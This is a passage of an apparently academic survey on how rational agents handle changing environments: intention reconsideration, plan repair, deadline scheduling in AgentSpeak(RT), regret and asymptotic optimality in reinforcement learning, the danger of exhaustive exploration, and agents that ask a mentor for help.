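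In their Tileworld experiments, this agent outperformed agents with fixed policies. However, Schut and Wooldridge assume that it knows the probabilities with which the environment changes and that these stay the same, which they acknowledge is demanding. An agent with fixed boldness doesn't need this information, although its designer does to choose how bold to make it. The experiment therefore shows what an agent can gain from this knowledge, but not how it could acquire it.

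The estimate also takes time. The model deducts for time spent deliberating but not for time spent deciding whether to deliberate, and an agent that tried to make that decision rationally too would face the same question again. *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, a forthcoming philosophy paper, argues that the existing detailed proposals are either too specific to one task or require too much computation. It suggests that an agent should reconsider when it can tell, with almost no effort, that an option incompatible with its intention is valuable enough in some respect.

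In the Tileworld, an agent might be able to read a hole's score immediately but need to plan to find the shortest way there around the obstacles. It could then reconsider its plan whenever a hole appeared with a much higher score than its current target. It would sometimes stop to consider a valuable hole that turned out to be out of reach, and ignore a modest one right next to it. Under the proposal, the agent tolerates such mistakes because the test is quick enough to use all the time.

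Khan's two kinds of agent are at opposite ends of this scale. The "optimizing" kind, from 2010, switches to a better combination of goals whenever one becomes possible, and the "committed" kind used in SR-APL does not. Suppose a courier with enough battery for one delivery sets off for its less important customer because the road to the more important one is closed. If that road then reopens, the optimizing courier turns round and the committed courier carries on.

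We can't use the Tileworld results to decide whether the committed or the optimizing agent is better, because an agent in Khan's theory revises its goals instantly. No outside event can occur during the revision, and the optimizing agent loses no time by reconsidering after every action. If someone built both agents, the optimizing one would need time for its calculations, and the committed one might then do better in some environments.

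### Repairing a plan before acting

Commitment saves time by making an agent reconsider less often. Making each reconsideration faster also saves time. Fritz and McIlraith do this by repairing the existing work of an agent that is still planning when outside events occur.

For each plan it considers, their planner works out what must be true now for the plan to succeed. For example, a football robot might consider turning towards the goal and then driving there with the ball. Its grippers are 10 centimetres long, so this works if the ball is less than 10 centimetres away. The planner stores this condition under the fact it depends on, the distance to the ball. When this distance changes, the planner checks only the conditions stored under it. If the ball has rolled closer, the condition still holds and the robot can keep its plan. The robot can ignore a teammate's movements if none of the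 conditions depend on them.

Fritz and McIlraith prove that the repaired plan is the same plan the planner would have found by replanning from scratch. They tested their planner on problems from an international planning competition. The TPP problems involve buying goods at several markets, and the Zenotravel problems involve flying passengers between cities. On the first TPP problem, they changed a single quantity by up to 50% after the planner had found a plan. Repair was on average about 34 times as fast as replanning when the old plan was still the best, and about 11 times as fast when the planner had to search further.

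They then changed the world repeatedly during planning and compared two methods. One repaired the search immediately after each change, and the other finished the original plan first and then dealt with all the changes together. In each run, ten changes of up to 80% occurred in the time it would normally take to solve the problem. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the planner found an up-to-date optimal plan within 30 times that time.

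| Problem | Repair after planning | Repair immediately |
|---|---|---|
| TPP 1 | 20% | 70% |
| TPP 2 | 10% | 82% |
| TPP 3 | 20% | 86% |
| Zenotravel 1 | 16% | 93% |
| Zenotravel 2 | 0% | 20% |
| Zenotravel 3 | 2% | 21% |

Here, responding to every change worked better than finishing first. This seems to contradict Pollack's result, but her agents were already carrying out their plans, whereas these runs ended as soon as the planner had a plan. Responding at once also took relatively little extra planning because the planner kept most of its earlier work. This agrees with Kinny and Georgeff's finding that cautious agents do better when planning takes little time.

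In the two harder Zenotravel problems, even immediate repair failed in about four out of five runs. Fritz and McIlraith want the agent to act only on a plan that is optimal when execution begins, so in those runs it would not have started before time ran out. Pollock's rule of acting on the best plan found so far would at least have let it start.

Their planner also assumes that no model of future outside events is available, so it adapts to events after they happen but doesn't prepare for them. If the courier's bridge is standing, such a planner will treat it as a safe way to B. It can revise the plan if the bridge collapses before the courier gets there, but revising the plan won't help if the bridge collapses while the courier is on it.

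### More events than the agent can handle

Sometimes an agent has a good plan for each event but not enough time to carry out all the plans. *Agent programming with priorities and deadlines* (Vikhorev, Alechina and Logan, 2011) defines rationality for this case. A rational agent does not start a task that it believes it can't finish by the deadline, and does not continue a task after its deadline passes. If it can't do everything, it favours the tasks with the highest priority.

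Their programming language, AgentSpeak(RT), goes through the agent's tasks from the highest priority to the lowest. It keeps each task that can meet its deadline without making a task it has already kept miss its own. The agent then works on the remaining tasks in order of deadline. In their example, a trading agent has three possible bids at time 1000:

| Bid | Priority | Time needed | Deadline |
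|---|---|---|---|
| For client 1 | 20 | 20 | 1100 |
| For client 2 | 15 | 20 | 1010 |
| For itself | 10 | 50 | 1060 |

The agent drops the bid for client 2, because it can't finish by 1010. It has time for the other two, so it starts on its own bid, which has the earlier deadline. At 1030, client 2 asks for another bid, which needs 20 units of time and has a deadline of 1065. The agent's own bid needs another 20 units. It can't finish both bids on time, so it abandons its own and loses 30 units of work.

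This agent reconsiders its schedule in every cycle, so it is cautious in Kinny and Georgeff's sense. This is practical because Vikhorev and colleagues keep the check simple. They prove that the agent responds to any event within two cycles of limited length, if there are limits on such things as how many beliefs and goals it can have and how long an action takes. The response may be a decision to ignore the event.

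The older language AgentSpeak(L) offers no such guarantee. It handles one event per cycle, so if it gives priority to one kind of event and those events arrive often enough, it never handles the others. AgentSpeak(RT) considers all new events in every cycle.

The designer also chooses a confidence level α, such as 0.9, and the agent allows enough time for each task to finish by its deadline with that probability. This guarantee holds only if no new events arrive. For a changing environment, Vikhorev and colleagues multiply three probabilities:

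P(task completed) = P(it fits into the schedule) × P(no more important tasks displace it) × α

Suppose the agent's own bid fits into the schedule, but a single request from a client would displace it. If such requests arrive at random, once every 100 units of time on average, the probability that none arrives in the 60 units before the deadline is e^(−0.6), or about 0.55. The agent then completes its bid with probability 0.55 × 0.9, or about 0.49, although the designer asked for 0.9. To calculate this, the designer must know how often requests arrive.

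Priorities rank tasks by importance but don't measure how much more one matters than another. A task with priority 20 that takes an hour will displace three tasks with priority 19 that take 20 minutes each, even if the three together are worth far more. The agent also considers tasks of equal priority in a fixed order, so it may keep one important task and one minor one when it had time for two important ones. Vikhorev and colleagues accept these flaws because finding the set with the most high-priority tasks is a hard combinatorial problem, and the deadlines could pass while the agent was solving it.

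## Agents that must learn what the environment does

In the examples so far, either the agent or its designer has known how the agent's world works. The courier knows that the bridge may collapse and that the ditch will strand it, and Schut and Wooldridge's agent knows how often the Tileworld changes. Researchers in reinforcement learning study agents that start without such knowledge. In each round the agent acts, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It has to use these to learn what its actions do, while collecting as much reward as it can.

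An agent's regret is the total reward that the best strategy for its environment would have collected, minus what the agent collected. Learning takes time, so some regret is unavoidable. Regret is usually required to be sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round approaches zero.

### Two worlds and one first move

Suppose an agent has to go left or right in the first round, and no later move makes any difference. In world L, going left brings a reward of 1 in every round forever, and going right brings 0. In world R, the rewards are swapped. The agent knows it is in one of these worlds, but not which.

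Let *p* be the probability that the agent's strategy starts by going left. The best strategy for either world collects *T* over *T* rounds, so the agent's expected regret is

(1 − *p*)*T* in world L and *pT* in world R.

These add up to *T*, so at least one of them is *T*/2 or more. The average shortfall is therefore at least half a point per round in one of the two worlds, however many rounds the agent plays. Tossing a fair coin gives exactly *T*/2 in both worlds, which is the lowest shortfall any strategy can guarantee.

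More options increase the worst-case regret. If there are ten possible first moves and ten worlds, each with a different good move, the agent must choose some move with probability 1/10 or less. In the world where that move is the good one, the agent's regret is at least 0.9*T*.

The proof requires only that the agent can make a mistake it can't undo. It holds even if the environment isn't hostile, nothing is random and the agent has unlimited computing power. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) makes the general point that if environments may contain traps, no agent can guarantee sublinear regret without further assumptions, even when it could be in only finitely many environments.

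An agent that believes it is in world L with probability 0.9 should go left if it maximises expected utility. If it is wrong, its regret is *T*.

### Mistakes the agent can undo

Now suppose the reward in each round depends only on that round's move. The agent can go left once and switch if it gets nothing, so its regret never exceeds 1. If switching takes 50 rounds, its regret is at most about 51. In both cases, its average regret per round approaches zero.

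The same idea works when outcomes are random. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter considers Markov decision processes that are ergodic, meaning that some strategy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. The courier's world is not ergodic, because no strategy gets the courier out of the ditch. It would be ergodic if the courier made a delivery every day and a truck pulled it out whenever it got stuck. The courier could then find out how often the bridge holds by crossing it repeatedly, and would lose a few days doing so.

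Hutter outlines a simple way to learn in such a world. The agent acts at random for *k* rounds, estimates from the results what each action does, and then follows the strategy that would be best if the estimates were right. Out of *m* rounds, the random phase loses at most a fraction *k*/*m* of the reward. Errors in the estimates reduce the reward per round by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*k*. Choosing *k* = *m*^(2/3) balances these two losses, which then both shrink in proportion to *m*^(−1/3). With a million rounds, the agent would act at random for 10,000 of them, or 1%. The constants depend on the environment and can be large if some states are hard to reach by chance.

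Hutter's main theorem covers any finite or countable class of environments. He calls a strategy self-optimizing in a class if its average reward approaches the best possible average in every environment in the class. A Bayesian agent gives each environment ν in the class a positive prior probability *w*_ν and maximises its expected reward. Hutter proves that if any strategy at all is self-optimizing in the class, the Bayesian agent's is too:

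1. Suppose some strategy falls short of the best possible total by Δ_ν in environment ν. Weighted by the prior, its average shortfall is Δ = Σ *w*_ν Δ_ν.
2. The Bayesian agent has the highest expected reward under this prior, so its own weighted average shortfall is at most Δ.
3. Shortfalls are never negative. The term for the true environment μ, which is *w*_μ times the agent's shortfall there, is therefore also at most Δ.
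4. The agent's shortfall in the true environment is at most Δ/*w*_μ.

If the agent gave the true environment a prior probability of only 0.01, it may lose up to 100 times Δ. But the factor of 100 doesn't grow with time, so the average shortfall per round still approaches zero if Δ grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

In such a class, a poor prior slows learning. In the two worlds above, no strategy is self-optimizing, so the theorem doesn't apply, and the prior determines whether the agent gets a reward of 1 forever or a reward of 0 forever.

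### Environments that react

Researchers in online learning usually define regret more narrowly. They compare the agent's loss in each round with the loss another action would have caused in that round, given the agent's actual earlier actions. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that this comparison loses much of its meaning if the environment reacts to the agent.

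They write *f*_t(*x*₁, …, *x*_t) for the loss in round *t*, which may depend on all the agent's actions so far. The usual measure, external regret, compares the agent with a fixed action *y* as follows:

Σ *f*_t(*x*₁, …, *x*_t) − Σ *f*_t(*x*₁, …, *x*_(t−1), *y*)

Arora and colleagues propose policy regret instead:

Σ *f*_t(*x*₁, …, *x*_t) − Σ *f*_t(*y*, …, *y*)

In both formulas, *y* is the action that makes the difference largest, and if the agent chooses at random, its losses are averages. The first formula uses a situation that could never occur, in which the agent plays *y* but the environment responds to the agent's real actions. The second uses the losses the agent would have had if it had played *y* from the start.

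An agent that goes right in world L has an external regret of 1, because going left would have been better in the first round, but both moves bring a reward of 0 from then on. Its policy regret is *T*. Arora and colleagues also describe an algorithm that finds an action that always leads to the maximum loss in the next round, whatever the agent does then. By repeating that action, the algorithm keeps its external regret low, since every alternative looks equally bad.

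*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines how the two measures are related. They can pull in opposite directions. Suppose a courier calls at the same door every round. Knocking politely costs it 0.2 in time and hammering costs 0.1, but if it hammered in the previous round, the annoyed doorkeeper makes it wait, which costs another 0.5. After the first round, the results are:

| Courier's habit | Loss per round | External regret per round | Policy regret per round |
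|---|---|---|---|
| Always knock politely | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Always hammer | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

The courier has to hammer in almost every round to keep its external regret sublinear, but its policy regret is then linear. Policy regret is the better measure here because the polite courier loses less time.

Arora and colleagues prove that no agent can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every environment that reacts to its actions. Their proof resembles the one with two worlds. Suppose the agent has some positive probability *p* of choosing a particular action first. If it does, the environment imposes the maximum loss in every later round; otherwise it imposes none. The agent then loses about *pT* on average over *T* rounds, but would have lost nothing by repeating any other action.

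The guarantee returns if the environment has a bounded memory, so that the loss depends only on the current action and the previous *m*. The agent can then take any ordinary learning algorithm and slow it down. It divides the rounds into batches of τ rounds, repeats one action throughout each batch, and reports only the average loss to the algorithm. After the first *m* rounds of a batch, the environment behaves as if the agent had always played that action, so most of the average is what policy regret requires. If the algorithm's external regret over *J* rounds is at most R(*J*), and τ is greater than *m*, the policy regret is at most

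τ R(*T*/τ) + *Tm*/τ + τ

Suppose R(*J*) is √*J* and the environment remembers three actions (*m* = 3). Over a million rounds with batches of 100, the bound is 10,000 + 30,000 + 100, or about 0.04 per round. Over a billion rounds with batches of 1,000, the bound is about 0.004 per round. In general, an algorithm whose external regret grows like √*T* gives a policy regret that grows like *T*^(2/3). The agent doesn't have to know *m*.

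Assuming bounded memory is another way of assuming that mistakes are recoverable, since each mistake stops affecting the environment after *m* rounds. A collapsed bridge breaks this assumption because its effects are permanent.

The bound also compares the agent only with strategies that repeat one action for ever. Suppose the courier has a stack of parcels to deliver, and the doorkeeper opens only if the courier has waited quietly for three rounds before knocking. Neither constant knocking nor constant waiting delivers a parcel. A courier that never delivers anything therefore has no policy regret by this measure, although waiting and then knocking would have worked every time.

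### Optimal from here on

Another response to the two worlds is to disregard what the agent lost by its first move and compare its prospects with the best it could still obtain. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) takes this approach. Let V\*(h) be the highest discounted value obtainable after history *h*, and V(h) the value of following the agent's own strategy from then on, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if V\*(h) − V(h) approaches zero as the history grows. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this difference over all rounds so far approaches zero, which allows infinitely many mistakes as long as they become rare. Each condition must hold in every environment in the class.

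An agent that goes right in world L meets even the strong condition from the second round onwards, because no action could then improve its results. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that, under their definitions, an agent counts as optimal once it is in an inescapable "hell", and they think this is probably unavoidable where mistakes can be permanent.

Even this forgiving standard is hard to meet when the environment could be any deterministic one that a computer program could simulate. Lattimore and Hutter prove three negative results:

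- No strategy is strongly optimal if a computer can calculate the discounting. Suppose "up" pays 1/2 and "down" pays nothing. A strongly optimal agent must at some point stop choosing "down" for long stretches. But there is another environment in which everything is the same up to that point, and after it a long stretch of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for ever. The agent never finds out.
- No strategy that a computer can calculate is even weakly optimal, because another program could predict each of the agent's actions and reward only the alternatives.
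- Under some kinds of discounting, no strategy of any kind is weakly optimal. In their example, an agent in round *t* cares as much about the next *t* rounds as about all the rounds after them. To discover a hidden reward, it might have to explore for as long as it has already lived, and doing this again and again costs too much.

If the agent discounts each round by the same factor, a weakly optimal strategy exists, though no computer could carry it out. The agent lists all the possible environments and acts as if the first one that fits its history were the true one. In round *k*, it also has a 1/*k* probability of starting a burst of random exploration that lasts about log *k* rounds. With natural logarithms, this comes to roughly 14 bursts in the first million rounds, none much longer than 14 rounds.

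The first negative result concerns strategies that fix every action, and an agent can avoid it by randomising. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves that an exploring agent called Inq is strongly optimal if its horizon is bounded, which is the case when the agent discounts every round by the same factor. Inq's probability of exploring approaches zero, so its expected loss from exploring does too, but it can still explore infinitely often.

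Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that exploring with probability 1/*t* in round *t* may not be enough. If something is visible only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the agent's chances of exploring in those rounds add up to just 1, so it will almost certainly explore in only finitely many of them. Inq therefore explores more when it expects to learn more.

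The task is easier when there are fewer possible environments. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) proves the result in its title for finite classes of environments and for infinite classes that are compact, a condition that makes them behave somewhat like finite ones. An optimistic agent acts as if it were in the most favourable environment it still considers possible. An optimistic courier might well drive into the ditch if, in one of those environments, a tunnel at the bottom led to B.

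### Ruling nothing out

Dominance was useful to the courier because the courier knew the rules of its world. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, consider an agent that rules out no computable environment. They call a strategy Pareto optimal if no other strategy dominates it in expected reward. Hutter had shown that his Bayesian agent meets this condition, but Leike and Hutter prove that every strategy meets it, so dominance cannot help such an agent choose between strategies.

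To see why, note that any strategy and any rival that might dominate it must first choose different actions at some history. One possible environment leads to that history, then gives the first strategy a reward of 1 forever and the rival 0 forever. The rival does worse there, so it doesn't dominate the first strategy. A courier that knows nothing about its world could therefore drive into the ditch on its first day without violating this standard. The planner that considered environments in which C-3PO's captors break their own rules had the same problem on a smaller scale.

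Maximising expected reward does distinguish between strategies, but which strategy is best then depends on the prior. Leike and Hutter demonstrate this with a "dogmatic prior", which can be built around any strategy that a computer can follow, however poor. The prior assigns a high probability to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows this strategy but never gives any reward again once it deviates. Following the strategy produces no evidence against this environment, so the agent never comes to consider it less likely.

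In their construction, the feared environment keeps a probability of 1/(1 + ε) for as long as the agent follows the chosen strategy, where ε is a small number that the designer of the prior chooses. The expected value of deviating is then at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε, so the agent follows the strategy as long as it expects more than ε from it. If the strategy predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly, it earns 1/3 per round on average, and the agent sticks to it although guessing at random would earn 1/2.

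Such an agent is coherent and maximises expected utility. Leike and Hutter acknowledge that this prior is unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. They note an exception for ergodic Markov decision processes, where a Bayesian agent whose horizon keeps growing eventually becomes optimal whatever its prior.

### Exploring until something breaks

Leike and Hutter doubt that weak asymptotic optimality is a good standard either. An agent can achieve it by entering a trap, and an agent built to achieve it must sometimes explore in ways it knows are very likely to be harmful or dangerous.

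Cohen and colleagues turned this worry into a theorem. They assume that the true environment has no "heaven", meaning that no course of action brings close to the maximum reward for ever. An agent that is strongly optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, then ends up either destroyed or incapacitated, with probability 1. The proof first shows that such an agent tries everything:

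1. Suppose that the agent keeps getting into some situation, but tries a certain sequence of actions there only finitely many times.
2. In another computable environment, everything is the same so far, but trying the sequence once more would bring the maximum reward for ever.
3. If the agent never tried it again, it would see the same things in both environments and would permanently fall short in the second. It would then not be asymptotically optimal.
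4. The agent therefore tries the sequence infinitely often.

If the agent keeps getting opportunities to do something that has at least probability ε of destroying it, it takes infinitely many of them. Its chance of surviving *n* of these is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows. It can avoid destruction only if such opportunities stop arising. Cohen and colleagues call that incapacitation, because an agent with no dangerous actions left can do very little. They prove a similar result for weakly optimal agents.

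A courier of this kind that drove past the ditch every day would eventually drive in, because even if it were almost certain that the ditch was fatal, it could never rule out that one more visit would be worthwhile. One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He did not jump, though it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

The theorem doesn't specify when the agent will be destroyed, and this may happen after any number of successful deliveries. The theorem also depends on the agent not ruling out any computable environment, so a courier that already knows that ditches don't lead to B has no reason to test one.

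A Bayesian agent may stop exploring before it comes to harm. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always pays 1/2. A risky action pays 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on, but the prior probability that this round never comes is 1/2. The agent discounts each round by a factor of 0.9. Trying the risky action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If it tries the action in round 100 and still gets nothing, any further attempt has an expected value of at most about 0.455, so the agent should give up for good. The agent is then not asymptotically optimal, since the action might start to pay in round 101. Cohen and colleagues consider giving up reasonable in view of their theorem.

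### Asking a mentor

Cohen and colleagues suggest that artificial agents may need something like parents, who let children explore and risk a broken arm but keep them away from dangers they couldn't recover from, such as a broken neck. An agent that can ask for help may not have to discover traps by falling into them. In the two worlds, one answer from a mentor who knows the right first move reduces the agent's regret from *T*/2 to zero, while a mentor who tosses a coin doesn't help.

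Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* gives a regret bound for an agent that can hand decisions to a mentor. The environment must be one of finitely many Markov decision processes, each with finitely many states. As Cohen and colleagues summarise the result, regret stays finite if the mentor always has a positive probability of choosing the best action. The agent takes an action in a given state only if it has seen the mentor take it there, so a courier whose mentor never drives into the ditch will never drive into it either.

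The mentor must have a positive probability of choosing well and must also stay out of traps, because some mistakes are fatal. In the two worlds, a mentor who went the right way 90% of the time would still leave the agent with an expected regret of 0.1*T*.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee for environments that may have infinitely many states. Mentee starts with a prior over possible environments and another over the strategies its mentor might be following. It needs the second prior because it may never be in the same state twice, so it can't rely on seeing what the mentor does in each one. The more it expects to learn by watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise, it acts to maximise its expected reward.

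They prove that if Mentee's horizon is bounded and its priors include the true environment and the mentor's true strategy, then its probability of asking approaches zero, and in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position. The probability approaches zero because the priors contain only a finite amount of uncertainty. An agent that kept asking with a probability above some fixed level would gain an infinite amount of information, which is impossible. Mentee does at least as well as the mentor because its predictions become accurate for both its own strategy and the mentor's, so it would detect if the mentor's were better.

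This guarantee is weaker than Kosoy's because it compares Mentee with the mentor, not with the best possible strategy. It also doesn't make Mentee safe, because although Mentee leaves exploration to the mentor, it may still fall into a trap while doing what it wrongly believes to be best.

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid. Some cells had dispensers that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, and about a fifth were traps that took away 30 points in every later round. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned a higher average reward than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, one of which was Inq. Those three agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps. The comparison shows how much a little help can improve results, but the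 other agents had no access to the mentor's knowledge of the traps.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) takes the same approach to online learning. Other researchers have suggested that a mentor watch the agent and block dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues think this kind of supervision is better if the mentor can recognise danger in time, because it interferes less with an agent that is doing well. But a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and so fail to see the danger when the agent begins it. The courier's mentor, for example, may never have left the road and may not know what lies in the field beside it.
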